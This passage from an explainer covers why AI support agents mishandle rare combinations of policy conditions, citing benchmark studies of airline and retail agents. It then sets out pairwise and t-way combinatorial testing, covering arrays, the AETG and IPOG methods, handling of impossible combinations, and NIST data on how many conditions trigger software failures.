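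A language model that meets an undefined combination has no such procedure unless someone supplies one, but it will usually produce an answer anyway. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a gap between two conditions. The airline's policy lets a customer cancel if the airline has cancelled the flight, and some customers in the test falsely claimed that it had. A new rule told the agent to check the flight's status whenever a customer made this claim. In the retest of that rule, Gemma went from failing all six attempts at the relevant task to passing all six.

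Gaps of this kind may be common. After each failed conversation, Zhang and colleagues used Gemma to look for a sentence in the policy or the added rules that would have prevented the failure. In 43.8% of 715 diagnoses, it found none. In another 8.7% the guidance was unclear or wrong, and in 3.9% it was in a document that the agent hadn't loaded. Gemma classified the remaining 43.6% as cases where the agent had read clear guidance but hadn't followed it. These shares cover all failures, not only interaction failures, and they rely on a small model's judgement.

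### The agent knows the rule and misses it

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, found this problem in three OpenAI models. They examined 142 failed tasks from five agent tests and marked the first step where each agent went wrong. In the airline tasks, breaking the airline's rules accounted for 21% of GPT-4.1's failures, 42% of GPT-4.1 mini's and 50% of o3's.

The models could apply the same rules correctly in isolation, but they made mistakes when the rules came with a customer's instructions, search results and the rest of a long conversation. The rule they broke most often, on changes to a reservation, itself depends on a combination of the time of purchase, the cabin and the customer's membership.

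Agents also made mistakes in simple arithmetic. One agent collected the handling times of all the relevant customer cases but calculated the wrong average. When Song and colleagues gave a model only the list of times, it consistently got the average right. They conclude that the models can do the arithmetic but that the surrounding information distracts them.

The mistakes may instead come from having to pick the relevant rule out of dozens, as a model must in a real conversation. Song and colleagues' test gives the model one rule and one case, which removes both the clutter and the need to choose, so its results don't show which of them caused the mistakes.

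COPAL's results suggest that irrelevant rules in the instructions aren't enough on their own to make agents fail. Its chatbots had the company's full list of rules in their instructions, 29 on average, and still got about 97% of the single-rule requests right. In the combined requests, more rules applied, and they favored different responses. Newer models may also be less easily distracted than those of 2025. GPT-5.6-sol solved 13 of 14 baggage conversations once it had loaded the right section.

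### One step changes the case for the next

One step can change the conditions for the next, as with the voucher and the cancelled item in the previous section. A customer might ask for a different size and a new delivery address for the same order. If changing the size also changes the order's status, the shop's software may reject an address change it would have accepted earlier. An agent that has only handled these requests separately has had no reason to consider which to do first.

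In the simulated airline, for example, the correct procedure for the same request depends on the customer's ticket. A customer with a basic-economy ticket who wants another flight must first upgrade to a better cabin, and the agent must make that upgrade as a separate step. For any other ticket, the agent must change the cabin and the flight in a single step. If it uses two, it leaves an extra payment record, and the task counts as a failure.

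Zhang and colleagues saw an agent mix up cabins in this way. Their system let Gemma write rules for itself after failures, and one rule extended a basic-economy procedure to other cabins. On the task that the rule broke, Gemma cited it in all six failed conversations. The system then removed the rule.

An upgrade can also change the baggage allowance. An agent that works out the allowance before upgrading may charge for bags that have become free, even though each calculation was correct when the agent made it.

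Zhang and colleagues labelled 13 of the retail tasks as ones in which the order of the customer's requests matters. Given the full policy, Gemma completed 53.8% of them, compared with 73.2% of all retail tasks. Thirteen tasks are too few to establish much, and some may be hard for other reasons.

The two steps don't have to belong to the same request. If an agent has $100 left in its budget and two $60 payments arrive at once, each is within the limit when the agent checks it alone, but together they exceed it. *AESP* prevents this by checking the budget and reserving the money in one operation, so no other payment can come in between.

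### The combination is scarce in the training data

A plausible and popular explanation for these failures is that language models learn from examples, and their training data includes few examples of any unusual combination. The most direct evidence for this comes from models that match images with captions.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) asked whether a model recognises a common object less well when the object appears in unusual company. The model was CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pictures and their captions. For each pair of words in the captions, the researchers calculated the *pointwise mutual information*, which compares how often the words occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

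PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) × p(y) ) ]

The measure is zero if the words are independent, positive if they occur together more often than they would if independent, and negative if they do so less often. In the previous section's example of correlated conditions, foreign currency and cross-border tax occurred together 16 times as often as they would if independent, so their PMI is 4 with a base-2 logarithm. Foreign currency without the tax, the tourist's case, made up 1% of requests instead of the 4.75% expected if the two were independent, so the PMI is about −2.2. The overall frequency of foreign currency is the same in both calculations.

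The researchers then made synthetic images of many pairs of objects and tested CLIP on them. Accuracy rose with PMI, with a correlation of 0.97, and differed by 14% between images in the top 5% and the bottom 5% of PMI. Accuracy was lower even for common objects when the pairing was unusual, which is the same pattern as a rare combination of ordinary conditions.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) used real images instead of synthetic ones and again found that frequencies in the training data predict how well CLIP handles several objects at once. The study covers only tangible objects because abstract concepts are harder to label and count, and the conditions of a return are nearly all abstract. A program can search captions for "dog" and "umbrella", but a text may describe an expired promotion without using the word "expired"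 or "promotion".

Similarly, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks that had seen the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it appeared as the object, even though they had learned both the word and the role of an object. One explanation the paper offers is that a network may learn to combine parts in an orderly way only for combinations it has already seen.

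Scarcity may matter less as training continues. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) trained models on speech addressed to children and tracked how well they connected words with the things described around them. Early in training, how often a word and its surroundings occurred together predicted well what the model had learned. In Transformers, the design behind today's language models, that relation later weakened while the models kept improving, so frequency alone can't explain their learning, at least for this skill.

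None of these four studies tested an agent, and a correlation in image recognition is a weak basis for predicting mistakes in refunds. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen et al., 2026) examined agents' training data directly. Of 34,772 example conversations, 40.9% contained at most two decisions for the agent to learn from, and only 10.0% contained a decision after a genuine error. Long chains of dependent steps were therefore scarce even in data that researchers had collected to teach agents such tasks.

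Selecting conversations at random makes rare sequences of steps even scarcer. If a sequence occurs in only one of the 34,772 conversations and a developer picks 11,600 at random, there is a two-in-three chance that the selection will not include it.

Hu and colleagues generated additional conversations around underrepresented sequences and used them to train five models of different sizes. Average scores on three tests of tool use rose by 16.9 to 29.8 percentage points, with the largest gains in tasks where later decisions depended on earlier ones. This would be expected if scarce combinations had been limiting the agents' performance. But the training also removed actions that the agent had no grounds for at the time, and it gave long and short conversations equal weight. These changes may also have contributed to the overall gain, so the share that came from adding scarce combinations could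 be much smaller.

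## How do pairwise and t-way testing get by with so few tests?

Each test request has a value for all 20 of the shop's conditions, so it covers one combination of values for each of the 190 pairs of conditions and each of the 1,140 triples.

Two yes/no conditions can combine in four ways: both present, only the first, only the second, or neither. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, so there are 190 × 4 = 760 pairs of values to cover. One test covers 190 of them, or a quarter. Four tests would cover them all if no pair of values occurred twice. With 20 conditions some repetition is unavoidable, but eight tests are enough to cover all 760.

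*Pairwise testing* means choosing tests so that, for any two conditions, every pair of their values occurs in at least one test. *t-way testing* does the same for every group of t conditions, so pairwise testing is the case t = 2. Both leave nearly all of the 1,048,576 full combinations untested, which makes sense if most failures need only a few conditions, as they seem to in ordinary software.

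A tester might try a plain request, then the same request with each complication on its own. For 20 complications, that takes 21 tests, and they miss every failure that needs two complications at once. *The AETG System* (Cohen, Dalal and colleagues, 1997) compares this approach with pairwise testing on phone calls with four features: the type of call, who pays, how the phone is connected and how the call ends. Each feature has three values. Nine tests that change one feature at a time cover 30 of the 54 pairs of values, whereas nine well-chosen tests cover all 54.

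### The smallest case

Three conditions from the worked return are enough to show how this works:

| Test | Split shipment | Foreign currency | Expired promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no |
| 011 | no | yes | yes |
| 101 | yes | no | yes |
| 110 | yes | yes | no |

Each test's name gives its values in order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Any two of the table's three columns contain no-no, no-yes, yes-no and yes-yes, so the four tests cover every pair of values, whereas exhaustive testing would take eight.

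But no test in the table has all three conditions. An agent could handle any two of them correctly, fail whenever all three occur together, and still pass all four tests.

The other four combinations, 111, 100, 010 and 001, also cover every pair, and they include the case with all three conditions present. Both sets satisfy the pairwise requirement, so whether a pairwise test catches a three-way failure depends on which set happens to be used. The set with 111 never has exactly two conditions present, so it will miss a failure that occurs on split shipments in a foreign currency only while the promotion is still running.

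*Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) makes the same point with a program that has to run on two operating systems, two kinds of processor and two internet protocols. Four tests cover every pair of settings, but none of them runs Windows on an Intel processor with the newer protocol.

Such a table is called a *covering array*. It has N rows, one per test, and k columns, one per condition, and each condition has v values. The array has strength t if, for every choice of t columns, each of the v^t combinations of values appears in at least one row. Mathematicians write this as CA(N; t, k, v), so the table above is a CA(4; 2, 3, 2). When conditions have different numbers of values, the definition is the same except that the number of combinations for each choice of t columns is the product of the numbers of values in those columns.

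### Eight tests for twenty conditions

For pairs of yes/no conditions, the smallest possible number of tests is known exactly. N tests can cover all pairs of n conditions if and only if

n ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Seven tests can handle up to C(6, 4) = 15 conditions and eight can handle up to C(7, 4) = 35, so 20 conditions need eight tests.

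| Tests | Most yes/no conditions they can cover in pairs |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 15 |
| 8 | 35 |
| 9 | 56 |
| 10 | 126 |
| 14 | 1,716 |

*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to mathematicians of the early 1970s and describes a construction that achieves it. With eight tests, each condition appears in test 1 and in exactly three of the other seven, and no two conditions appear in the same three. There are C(7, 3) = 35 ways to choose three tests out of seven, which is why the limit is 35 conditions.

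The seven tests cover all four combinations of any two conditions, such as a gift and a partial return. Test 1 has both. Each condition is in three tests, but no two conditions are in the same three, so some test has the gift without the partial return and another has the partial return without the gift. Together, the two conditions appear in at most six of the seven tests, so at least one test has neither.

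Test 1 is an absurd request because it has all 20 complications at once. A tester can change that by swapping "present" and "absent" throughout a condition's column. For any pair of conditions, the swap only exchanges the four combinations with one another, so the table still covers every pair. Doing this to ten columns leaves test 1 with ten complications.

### Triples and larger groups

No such simple formula exists for triples, but random tests give a useful estimate. Suppose the tester picks each value at random, by flipping a coin for each yes/no condition. A particular combination of values for t conditions then appears in a given test with probability v^−t, which is 1/4 for pairs and 1/8 for triples. It is missing from all N tests with probability (1 − v^−t)^N. There are C(k, t) groups of t conditions, and v^t combinations of values in each, so the expected number of combinations that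 N random tests leave uncovered is

C(k, t) × v^t × (1 − v^−t)^N

For pairs of 20 yes/no conditions, this is 760 × 0.75^N. It falls below one at 24 tests, when it is 0.76. A table can't have 0.76 of a gap, so if the average over all random tables is below one, at least one of those tables has no gaps. A table of 24 tests that covers every pair must therefore exist. The same calculation works for larger groups:

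| Size of group (t) | Tests for 20 conditions | Tests for 40 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 28 |
| 3 | 69 | 85 |
| 4 | 175 | 220 |
| 5 | 414 | 532 |
| 6 | 935 | 1,227 |

These estimates are too high because well-designed tests repeat combinations less often than tests set by coin flips. The minimum number of tests that covers every pair is eight for 20 conditions and nine for 40. For every triple of ten conditions, the estimate is 52 tests, but *Combinatorial Software Testing* includes a table that covers them in 13.

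Even so, the shop could afford 69 tests. At the 150 runs per combination and 44 cents per run assumed earlier, they would cost about $4,600, compared with $409,000 for running every combination of up to four conditions.

A tester without software for designing tables could flip a coin to set each condition in each test. With 20 conditions, 24 random tests may well miss some pairs, but 40 have at least a 99% chance of covering every pair, and 103 have the same chance of covering every triple.

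The number of tests grows slowly with the number of conditions because each random test removes, on average, the same fraction of the remaining gaps. For pairs, that fraction is a quarter. Going from 20 to 40 conditions creates about four times as many pairs, and four or five more tests are enough to reduce the gaps by a factor of four. The number of full combinations, meanwhile, grows by a factor of about a million. More generally, setting the formula equal to one and solving for N gives approximately

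N ≈ v^t × ln(C(k, t) × v^t)

The number of conditions, k, appears only inside the logarithm, while the group size, t, also appears outside it as an exponent. Each test contains one of the v^t combinations for each group, so increasing t makes each test cover a smaller share of the combinations not yet covered. With yes/no conditions, that share halves each time t rises by one, and the number of groups also grows. In the table for 20 conditions, each increase of one in t multiplies the number of tests by 2.3 to 2.9.

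The number of tests also grows when a condition has more values. If the shop replaces "foreign currency" with a choice among ten currencies, each currency has to appear both with and without a split shipment, so pairwise testing needs at least 10 × 2 = 20 tests instead of eight. If a second condition also has ten values, the minimum rises to 10 × 10 = 100.

Cohen and colleagues saw this effect in two releases of a network monitoring system. The earlier release had 61 parameters and 7.4 × 10^25 combinations, and needed 41 pairwise tests. The later one had 75 parameters and 5.5 × 10^29 combinations, but needed only 28 tests, because only one of its parameters had four values, compared with 15 parameters in the earlier release.

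### From experiments to software

Statisticians had a similar table decades before software testers did. A researcher studying how seed, fertiliser and watering affect a crop can't plant a field for every combination either. In the 1940s, the statistician C. R. Rao described *orthogonal arrays*, tables in which every combination of values for any t factors occurs the same number of times. The engineer Genichi Taguchi later popularised them in manufacturing.

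The equal numbers matter in an experiment because the aim is to estimate how much each factor contributes, and an unbalanced table can make it hard to separate one factor's effect from another's. In the 1980s and early 1990s, software engineers borrowed these tables unchanged. Cohen and colleagues cite Robert Mandl's work on testing compilers and a test of an AT&T email system, among other examples.

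A software tester, however, mainly wants to know whether a combination causes a failure, and a single test containing it can show that. Covering arrays therefore drop the balance requirement, so they need far fewer tests. According to Cohen and colleagues, a balanced table for pairs of 100 yes/no conditions needs at least 101 tests, whereas a covering array needs ten.

Dropping balance also makes it easier to leave out impossible cases. If a combination can't occur, removing it from a balanced table makes the counts for other combinations uneven. In a covering array, the tester only has to make sure that every other combination still appears in at least one test.

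### Building a table step by step

In most real lists, the conditions have different numbers of values, so testers use software that builds the table piece by piece. The software is usually *greedy*, meaning that each step covers as many new combinations as it can without planning ahead.

Cohen and colleagues built AETG, a system that adds one test at a time. They prove that if every condition has v values, some test always covers at least 1/v² of the pairs still missing. This is because each missing pair occurs in 1/v² of all possible tests, so the average test covers that share of the missing pairs, and the best test covers at least as many.

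Finding the best test would require searching all the combinations, so AETG instead generates 50 candidates and keeps the one that covers the most new pairs. It starts each candidate with the value that occurs in the most uncovered pairs, then goes through the other conditions in random order and gives each one the value that adds the most new pairs.

Lei, Kacker and colleagues, in *IPOG*, describe a method that adds one condition at a time instead. *Pairwise Testing and Beyond*, a set of slides on the NIST website, shows the pairwise version on an example small enough to do by hand. Applied to a return, it might have these conditions:

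- parcels: one or several
- currency: home or foreign
- promotion: none, running or expired

There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 full combinations. The method begins with the four combinations of parcels and currency, then adds the promotion so that each of its three values appears with both numbers of parcels and both currencies. That makes 12 new pairs to cover.

The next step is *horizontal growth*, which extends the existing tests by giving each one a value for the new condition:

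1. One parcel, home currency. Any promotion value covers two new pairs, so take "none".
2. One parcel, foreign currency. "None" has already met one parcel and would add only one new pair. "Running" adds two, so take that.
3. Several parcels, home currency. "Running" and "expired" would each add two. Take "expired".
4. Several parcels, foreign currency. "None" adds two, and the others add one each. Take "none".

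These four tests cover eight of the 12 new pairs. *Vertical growth* then adds tests for the remaining four. The method first adds a test with several parcels and a running promotion, leaving the currency open. It then fills in the home currency, so the same test also covers the pair of home currency and running promotion. A second new test, with one parcel, a foreign currency and an expired promotion, covers the last two pairs.

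| Test | Parcels | Currency | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one | home | none |
| 2 | one | foreign | running |
| 3 | several | home | expired |
| 4 | several | foreign | none |
| 5 | several | home | running |
| 6 | one | foreign | expired |

Six tests is the minimum here, because each of the three promotion values has to be paired with each of the two currencies. But no test in the table combines several parcels, a foreign currency and an expired promotion, the combination that caused trouble in the worked return.

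The method could have produced the missing combination. In step 3, "running" was just as good as "expired". If the method takes "running" there, "expired" ties with "none" in step 4, and choosing "expired" produces the missing combination. The finished table still has six tests. Whether pairwise testing catches this case depends on how the program breaks ties.

Greedy methods don't always find the smallest table. Lei and colleagues work through a three-way example with three yes/no parameters and one that has three values, and end up with 14 tests, but 12 are enough. Two of the three values can each be combined with the yes/no settings 000, 011, 101 and 110, and the remaining value with 111, 100, 010 and 001.

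Most testers build these tables with one of two free programs. ACTS, from NIST, grew out of Lei and colleagues' software and builds tables that cover groups of up to six conditions. PICT, from Microsoft, reads a text file that lists the conditions, their values and any rules about which values can go together, and prints a table of tests. It covers pairs unless the user asks for larger groups. With either program, the tester still has to decide which conditions to list and what the correct refund is.

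### Combinations that can't occur

If the shop sends every foreign-currency order in a single parcel, test 110 in the four-test table is impossible. It was also the only test that paired a foreign currency with an unexpired promotion, and the only one that paired a split shipment with an unexpired promotion. The tester has to replace it with 100 and 010 to cover those pairs, which brings the table to five tests. In a table for 20 conditions, deleting one test can remove many valid pairs, so the tester has to give the program the rules about impossible combinations before it builds the table.

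The tester doesn't have to list every rule, because some follow from others. If every customs claim involves a cross-border order, and every cross-border order has a tracking number, then a customs claim without a tracking number can't occur. A program that doesn't derive this rule will search for a valid test covering that impossible combination.

Rules can also involve more than two conditions. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. One of the browsers works on Linux only over a private network. This rule removes two of the 36 combinations, and nine tests cover every pair that occurs in the other 34.

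Rules made the table longer in the example of the single parcel, but they can also make it shorter. Serra and colleagues show that both can happen with yes/no conditions. Suppose an item may be unopened, damaged by use or lost in the post, but never more than one of these. Three tests, one for each, cover every valid pair, while four would be needed without the rule. Now add an unrelated condition, such as a foreign currency. Each of the three states has to occur both with and without it, so the table needs six tests, compared with five for four unrestricted conditions.

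Serra and colleagues also used programs to search for the smallest table for each of 300 random problems, with 10 to 50 yes/no conditions and 1 to 80 forbidden pairs. Among the problems solved exactly, having up to ten forbidden pairs generally increased the number of tests needed, while having 20 or more could increase or reduce it. Their faster method doesn't guarantee the smallest table, but whenever it produced a table, that table was at least as small as those from ACTS and five other methods. It sometimes ran out of time on problems where the others did not.

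This matters most when each test takes a long time. Cohen and colleagues describe a test of free-phone calls in which each scenario took a few hours. Rules reduced 480 scenarios to 336, and pairwise testing reduced those to 30. When an agent run takes only 30 seconds, the shop gains little from saving one more test.

A wrong rule could do more harm than a few unnecessary tests. Suppose a tester assumes that a foreign currency always means cross-border tax, and forbids tests that have the first without the second. The program will then never generate a test in which a tourist pays in a foreign currency and collects the goods in the shop. The table will still look complete, because the program counts only the pairs that the rules allow.

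Some conditions can occur together, but one keeps the test from exercising the others. If the return window has closed, a correct agent refuses the return without calculating a refund, so the test doesn't check how the agent handles expired promotions or exchange rates, even though the table counts those pairs as covered. AETG deals with a similar problem by putting only one invalid value in each test. The shop could likewise keep a separate set of tests for returns that the agent should refuse.

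### Extra tests for the conditions that matter most

A tester can choose different strengths for different parts of the list. In the worked example, a partial return, an expired promotion, a foreign currency and a split shipment all affect the refund, so the shop might want to test every combination of these four while covering only pairs among the rest.

That takes 16 tests, because four yes/no conditions have 16 combinations. Each of the four is present in eight tests. The tester then puts each of the other 16 conditions in eight tests too, choosing them so that no two columns in the table are identical or exact opposites. Serra and colleagues prove that such a table covers every pair. There are 6,435 suitable columns for 16 tests, and only 20 are needed.

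With 16 tests instead of eight, the shop is certain to test the return that has all four complications. Covering every group of four among all 20 conditions would take up to 175 tests. To cover important conditions more thoroughly than the rest, AETG first generates the tests for those conditions and then fills in the rest of each row.

Testers can also *seed* the program with cases they already want to run, such as past failures or a request that once led to a complaint. AETG keeps those cases unchanged and adds tests for the pairs they don't cover. It can also complete a case if the tester has specified only some of the values. Ordinary requests make poor seeds because a request with one complication contains no pair of complications, so the program must still add nearly as many tests as it would without them.

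If time or money may run out, the order of the tests matters too. Qin and colleagues distinguish between reordering a finished set and taking the order into account while generating it. A simple approach is to always run the test that covers the most new pairs next. With 20 conditions, there are 760 pairs to cover. If the second test reverses every value in the first, the two tests cover half of them, and the third can add at most 100 more. The shop could also weight each pair by how much a mistake would cost, so that a test with a foreign currency and a partial return runs before one with a gift and a late delivery.

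### Designed tests and real requests

In a balanced design, each condition is present in half of the tests. In the shop's traffic, each is present in 5% of requests. If the tester chooses values by coin flip, the difference looks like this:

| | Designed tests | Replayed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of conditions present, out of 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that a test has two given conditions | 1 in 4 | 1 in 400 |
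| Chance that a test has three given conditions | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Tests until fewer than one triple, on average, has never appeared with all three conditions present | 53 | about 56,300 |

A designed test is 1,000 times as likely as a replayed request to contain a given combination of three conditions, so a few dozen designed tests can include combinations that would not come up in a pilot with thousands of customers.

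But designed tests are unlike ordinary requests, which almost never have ten complications. If the agent fails such a test, the cause may be a pair of conditions that will often occur together in customers' requests, or the agent may just be unable to handle ten complications at once. The failure rate on designed tests also doesn't estimate the failure rate in use. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their phone calls, two-thirds of which end in a busy signal or a blocked line. They recommend using designed tests alongside tests based on normal use.

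To make each designed test resemble a difficult but believable request, the shop could also limit it to four complications, but this would require more tests. Each of the 20 complications must appear with the other 19, and each test pairs it with only three of them, so it must appear in at least seven tests. Covering all the pairs therefore takes at least 20 × 7 / 4 = 35 tests instead of eight. Each test contains only four triples, so covering all 1,140 triples takes at least 285 tests, which would cost about $19,000 at 150 runs each.

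## How many conditions does it take to make ordinary software fail?

In ordinary software, one or two conditions are enough to trigger most failures. Fewer failures need three conditions, fewer still need four, and none that NIST researchers have collected needs more than six. Kuhn calls this pattern the *interaction rule* in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*.

The case for t-way testing depends on this rule. If every failure in a program needs at most t conditions, a set of tests that covers every t-way combination contains the trigger for every failure, and running the other combinations would reveal nothing new. For the shop's 20 conditions, covering every group of six takes at most 935 tests. At the prices assumed earlier, those tests would cost about $62,000, compared with $69 million for testing every combination.

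*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) limits this argument to programs whose behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events and whose variables each have a small number of separate values. An order total can be any amount, so a tester has to divide the amounts into ranges, test one amount from each and assume that the program treats the rest of the range in the same way. A tester who used 4 litres per minute to represent the range from 0 to 5 would have missed the fault in the ventilator that failed below 2.2, even after testing every combination on the list.

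A tester also can't know in advance how many conditions the worst failure needs. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo suggest looking at the failure history of similar programs and adding a margin. If failures in those programs have never needed more than four conditions, the tester should cover groups of five.

### Counting the conditions

NIST's figures come from people reading failure reports and counting the conditions that each failure needed. The NIST guide by Kuhn and colleagues brings six sets of results together. Each column shows the share of failures that need no more than the given number of conditions:

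| Conditions | Medical devices | NASA database | Browser | Server | Network security | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 68% | 29% | 42% | 17% | not reported |
| 2 | 97% | 93% | 76% | 70% | 62% | 53% |
| 3 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 89% | 87% | 74% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 96% | 98% | 89% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

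The first four columns come from NIST's studies of 1999 to 2004, and the other two from work published in 2006. The last column deserves the least weight because, according to NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, researchers planted the errors in that program, a module that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The errors in the other five columns occurred naturally.

The medical column covers 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, because the other reports didn't give enough detail to count the conditions. The NASA column covers 329 error reports that developers filed while building and testing a large system for storing scientific data.

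The data in the browser and server columns come from Kuhn and Reilly (2002), *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*. They read 194 reports about the Mozilla browser, covering every bug that its developers had marked as critical, verified and fixed. They also read 171 reports about the Apache web server. One Mozilla report described a subscription window that stayed blank until the user typed a search term. Kuhn and Reilly counted opening the window as the single condition for that failure.

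The conditions in many reports were harder to count. People who reported server bugs often listed all their configuration settings, although perhaps only one or two mattered, so some of the server's counts may be too high. Browser reports often named a single function as the trigger, but that function may have set several conditions, so some of the browser's counts may be too low. Some server reports gave only a web page that caused the failure, without explaining what was special about it.

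The top row also makes pairwise testing look better at finding interaction failures than it is. A failure that needs only one condition isn't an interaction failure, and a tester who tries each value once will find it. Without those failures, the shares look like this:

| | Share of interaction failures that need two conditions | Share that need two or three |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 91% | 97% |
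| NASA database | 78% | 94% |
| Browser | 67% | 93% |
| Network security | 54% | 84% |
| Server | 49% | 82% |

Pairwise testing therefore guarantees including the trigger for only about half of the server's interaction failures, though it may include some of the others by chance.

### Why failures thin out

Programs make most of their decisions with statements of the form "if this is true, do that". Kuhn and colleagues counted the variables in 7,685 such decisions in the software of five aircraft systems. Of these decisions, 74.1% depended on one variable, 19.6% on two, and 4.5% on three. Failures should rarely need many conditions if few decisions depend on many variables.

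The failures in most of the columns needed more conditions than single decisions did. One reason is that programmers put decisions inside other decisions. A program might check whether the pressure is below 10 and, only if it is, whether the volume is above 300. Each decision has one variable, but a mistake in the code that follows the second check causes a failure only when both conditions are true.

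Kacker and Kuhn (2016) turned this explanation into a mathematical model in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*. The model uses the distribution of variables in decisions and the share of t-way combinations that testing has already covered. It closely reproduces the observed distribution of failures.

The model explains why failures that need many conditions are rare, but it doesn't set a limit at six. Nineteen of the aircraft decisions used seven or more variables, and one used 19. A mistake in one of those decisions could well take more than six conditions to trigger.

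### Every configuration of one program

Failure reports cover only the failures that somebody noticed. Halin and colleagues avoided this problem by testing all 26,256 configurations in their study of JHipster, a web application generator. More than a third of the configurations failed, but six faults explained 99.1% of the failures.

Five of the six faults needed two conditions. For example, every application that used the MongoDB database and let users log in through a social network failed to compile, because the programmers had left out one line of code. The sixth needed four. It affected applications that used the MariaDB database and the Docker packaging tool, ran as a single program and had no search engine.

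This supports the interaction rule, though six faults in one program are weak evidence for the exact percentages. The tests checked only whether each application compiled, built and passed its own automatic tests, so an application that built correctly but calculated a wrong price could have passed.

Halin and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study of 43 bugs in the Linux operating system. Of those bugs, 22 needed two conditions, and three was the next most common number.

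### When order matters

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2015) studied 198 randomly selected, user-reported failures in five widely used systems that store and process data across many machines. They reconstructed each failure from the report, the error logs, the code and the eventual fix. They counted events, such as a machine crashing or the system moving data between machines, rather than conditions.

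Only 23% of the failures needed just one event, but 90% needed no more than three. NIST's figures for three conditions are similar, at 89% for the server and 95% for the browser, although the two groups counted different things.

The order of events was a bigger problem. It mattered in about two-thirds of the 198 failures, or 88% of those that needed more than one event. Even the right events in the right order were not certain to cause 26% of all the failures, including some that depended on order, often because the timing also had to be right.

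One failure in HBase, a database system, shows what this means for a covering array. HBase moved data from an overloaded machine to a less busy one, then deleted the marker it had used to track the move. Just after that, the second machine crashed. When HBase gave the data to a third machine, it tried to delete the marker again, and the resulting error brought down the whole system. If the second machine had crashed before the first deletion, the system would not have failed.

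A covering array with one column for moving data and another for a crash would include a test with both, but that test would pass unless the crash came at the right moment. Although the failure needs only two events, as the interaction rule predicts, pairwise testing could still miss it. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo excluded such cases by requiring that a program's behaviour not depend on complicated sequences. Most of the failures in the systems that Yuan and colleagues studied fall under this exclusion.

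Testers can deal with part of this problem by treating the order as a condition, with values such as "cancelled before using the voucher" and "cancelled afterwards". The guide by Kuhn and colleagues also describes a separate kind of covering array for sequences. Neither method helps with timing. But Yuan and colleagues could reproduce 77% of the failures with a small test of one part of the program, and 98% needed no more than three machines. Testers who know which events to try can therefore trigger most of these failures without a copy of the full system.

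### The failures nobody reported

Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge that the reports they read may contain mostly bugs that are easy to find. A bug that needs only one condition shows up quickly, but one that needs seven may go unnoticed for years. Failures that need many conditions could therefore be much more common than the table shows.

If each condition is present in 5% of a shop's return requests and the conditions are independent, a particular group of six occurs together in one request in 64 million. With 500,000 requests a year, the shop would wait 128 years on average to see it. So even if the software mishandled that group every time, the shop's failure records would almost certainly not show it.

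A fault that goes unnoticed because it is rarely triggered also does less harm. The undercount of these faults is therefore a serious objection to the claim that no failure needs more than six conditions, but a weaker objection to using that rule to decide what to test first. The second objection is stronger when conditions occur together more often than they would by chance, as they do after a big sale.

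Halin and colleagues knew every failing configuration of JHipster, including those no user had tried, so they could directly check how complete users' bug reports were. They compared their six faults with the project's public list of reported problems and found that users had reported the important ones. They conclude that such a list is a good approximation of the full set of faults. However, the JHipster community took several weeks to find and repair the six, even with many users trying different options. A program with fewer users might have a less complete list.

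NIST also cites several studies in which testing all four- to six-way combinations detected every fault that exhaustive testing had found. Such comparisons are possible only for programs small enough to test exhaustively, so they can't show whether the same is true of larger ones.

A related objection comes from NIST itself. In his slides, Kuhn suggests that simple faults disappear first as people use a program and developers repair what they find, so the remaining faults take more conditions to trigger. He compares each program's results with its number of users. The NASA database had tens of users, all of them testers, and 93% of its failures needed at most two conditions. The figure was 97% for the medical devices, which had hundreds of users. It was 76% for the browser and 70% for the server, which each had tens of millions.

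The shop's pilot of 2,000 requests supports the same conclusion, since it would include nearly every pair of conditions but miss most combinations of three. Fixing every failure found in the pilot would therefore remove most of the failures that require one or two conditions but leave most of those that require three.

Yet Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo looked for this effect in 2004 and didn't find a clear difference between finished products and programs still in development. The medical devices were finished products and had the simplest failures. The browser and server reports came from early releases that developers were still changing. Size could also explain part of the pattern, since the medical programs were mostly much smaller than the browser. But the server's failures needed more conditions than the NASA database's, even though both had roughly 100,000 lines of code.

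The number of users fits these results better than whether the software was finished, because few people used each medical device. This explanation is plausible but has little support, because there are so few programs and the server counts may be too high. A team that has already run a pilot still has good reason to take it seriously, since covering pairs of conditions would mostly repeat what the pilot tested, while covering triples would give the team more new information.

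Tutorial slides from SBA Research (2019) add results for the MySQL database, among others, and still show no failure that involved more than six variables. Kuhn and colleagues counted the conditions needed to trigger 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable. Of these, 93% needed one condition and none needed more than three. Because they are all one kind of failure, they give little evidence about how many conditions other failures in the same programs would need.

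### Leaving a condition off the list

The software testers James Bach and Patrick Schroeder argued that people oversell pairwise testing, because it works only if the tester has chosen the right conditions and values. A covering array covers combinations of the conditions and values the tester listed, but no others.

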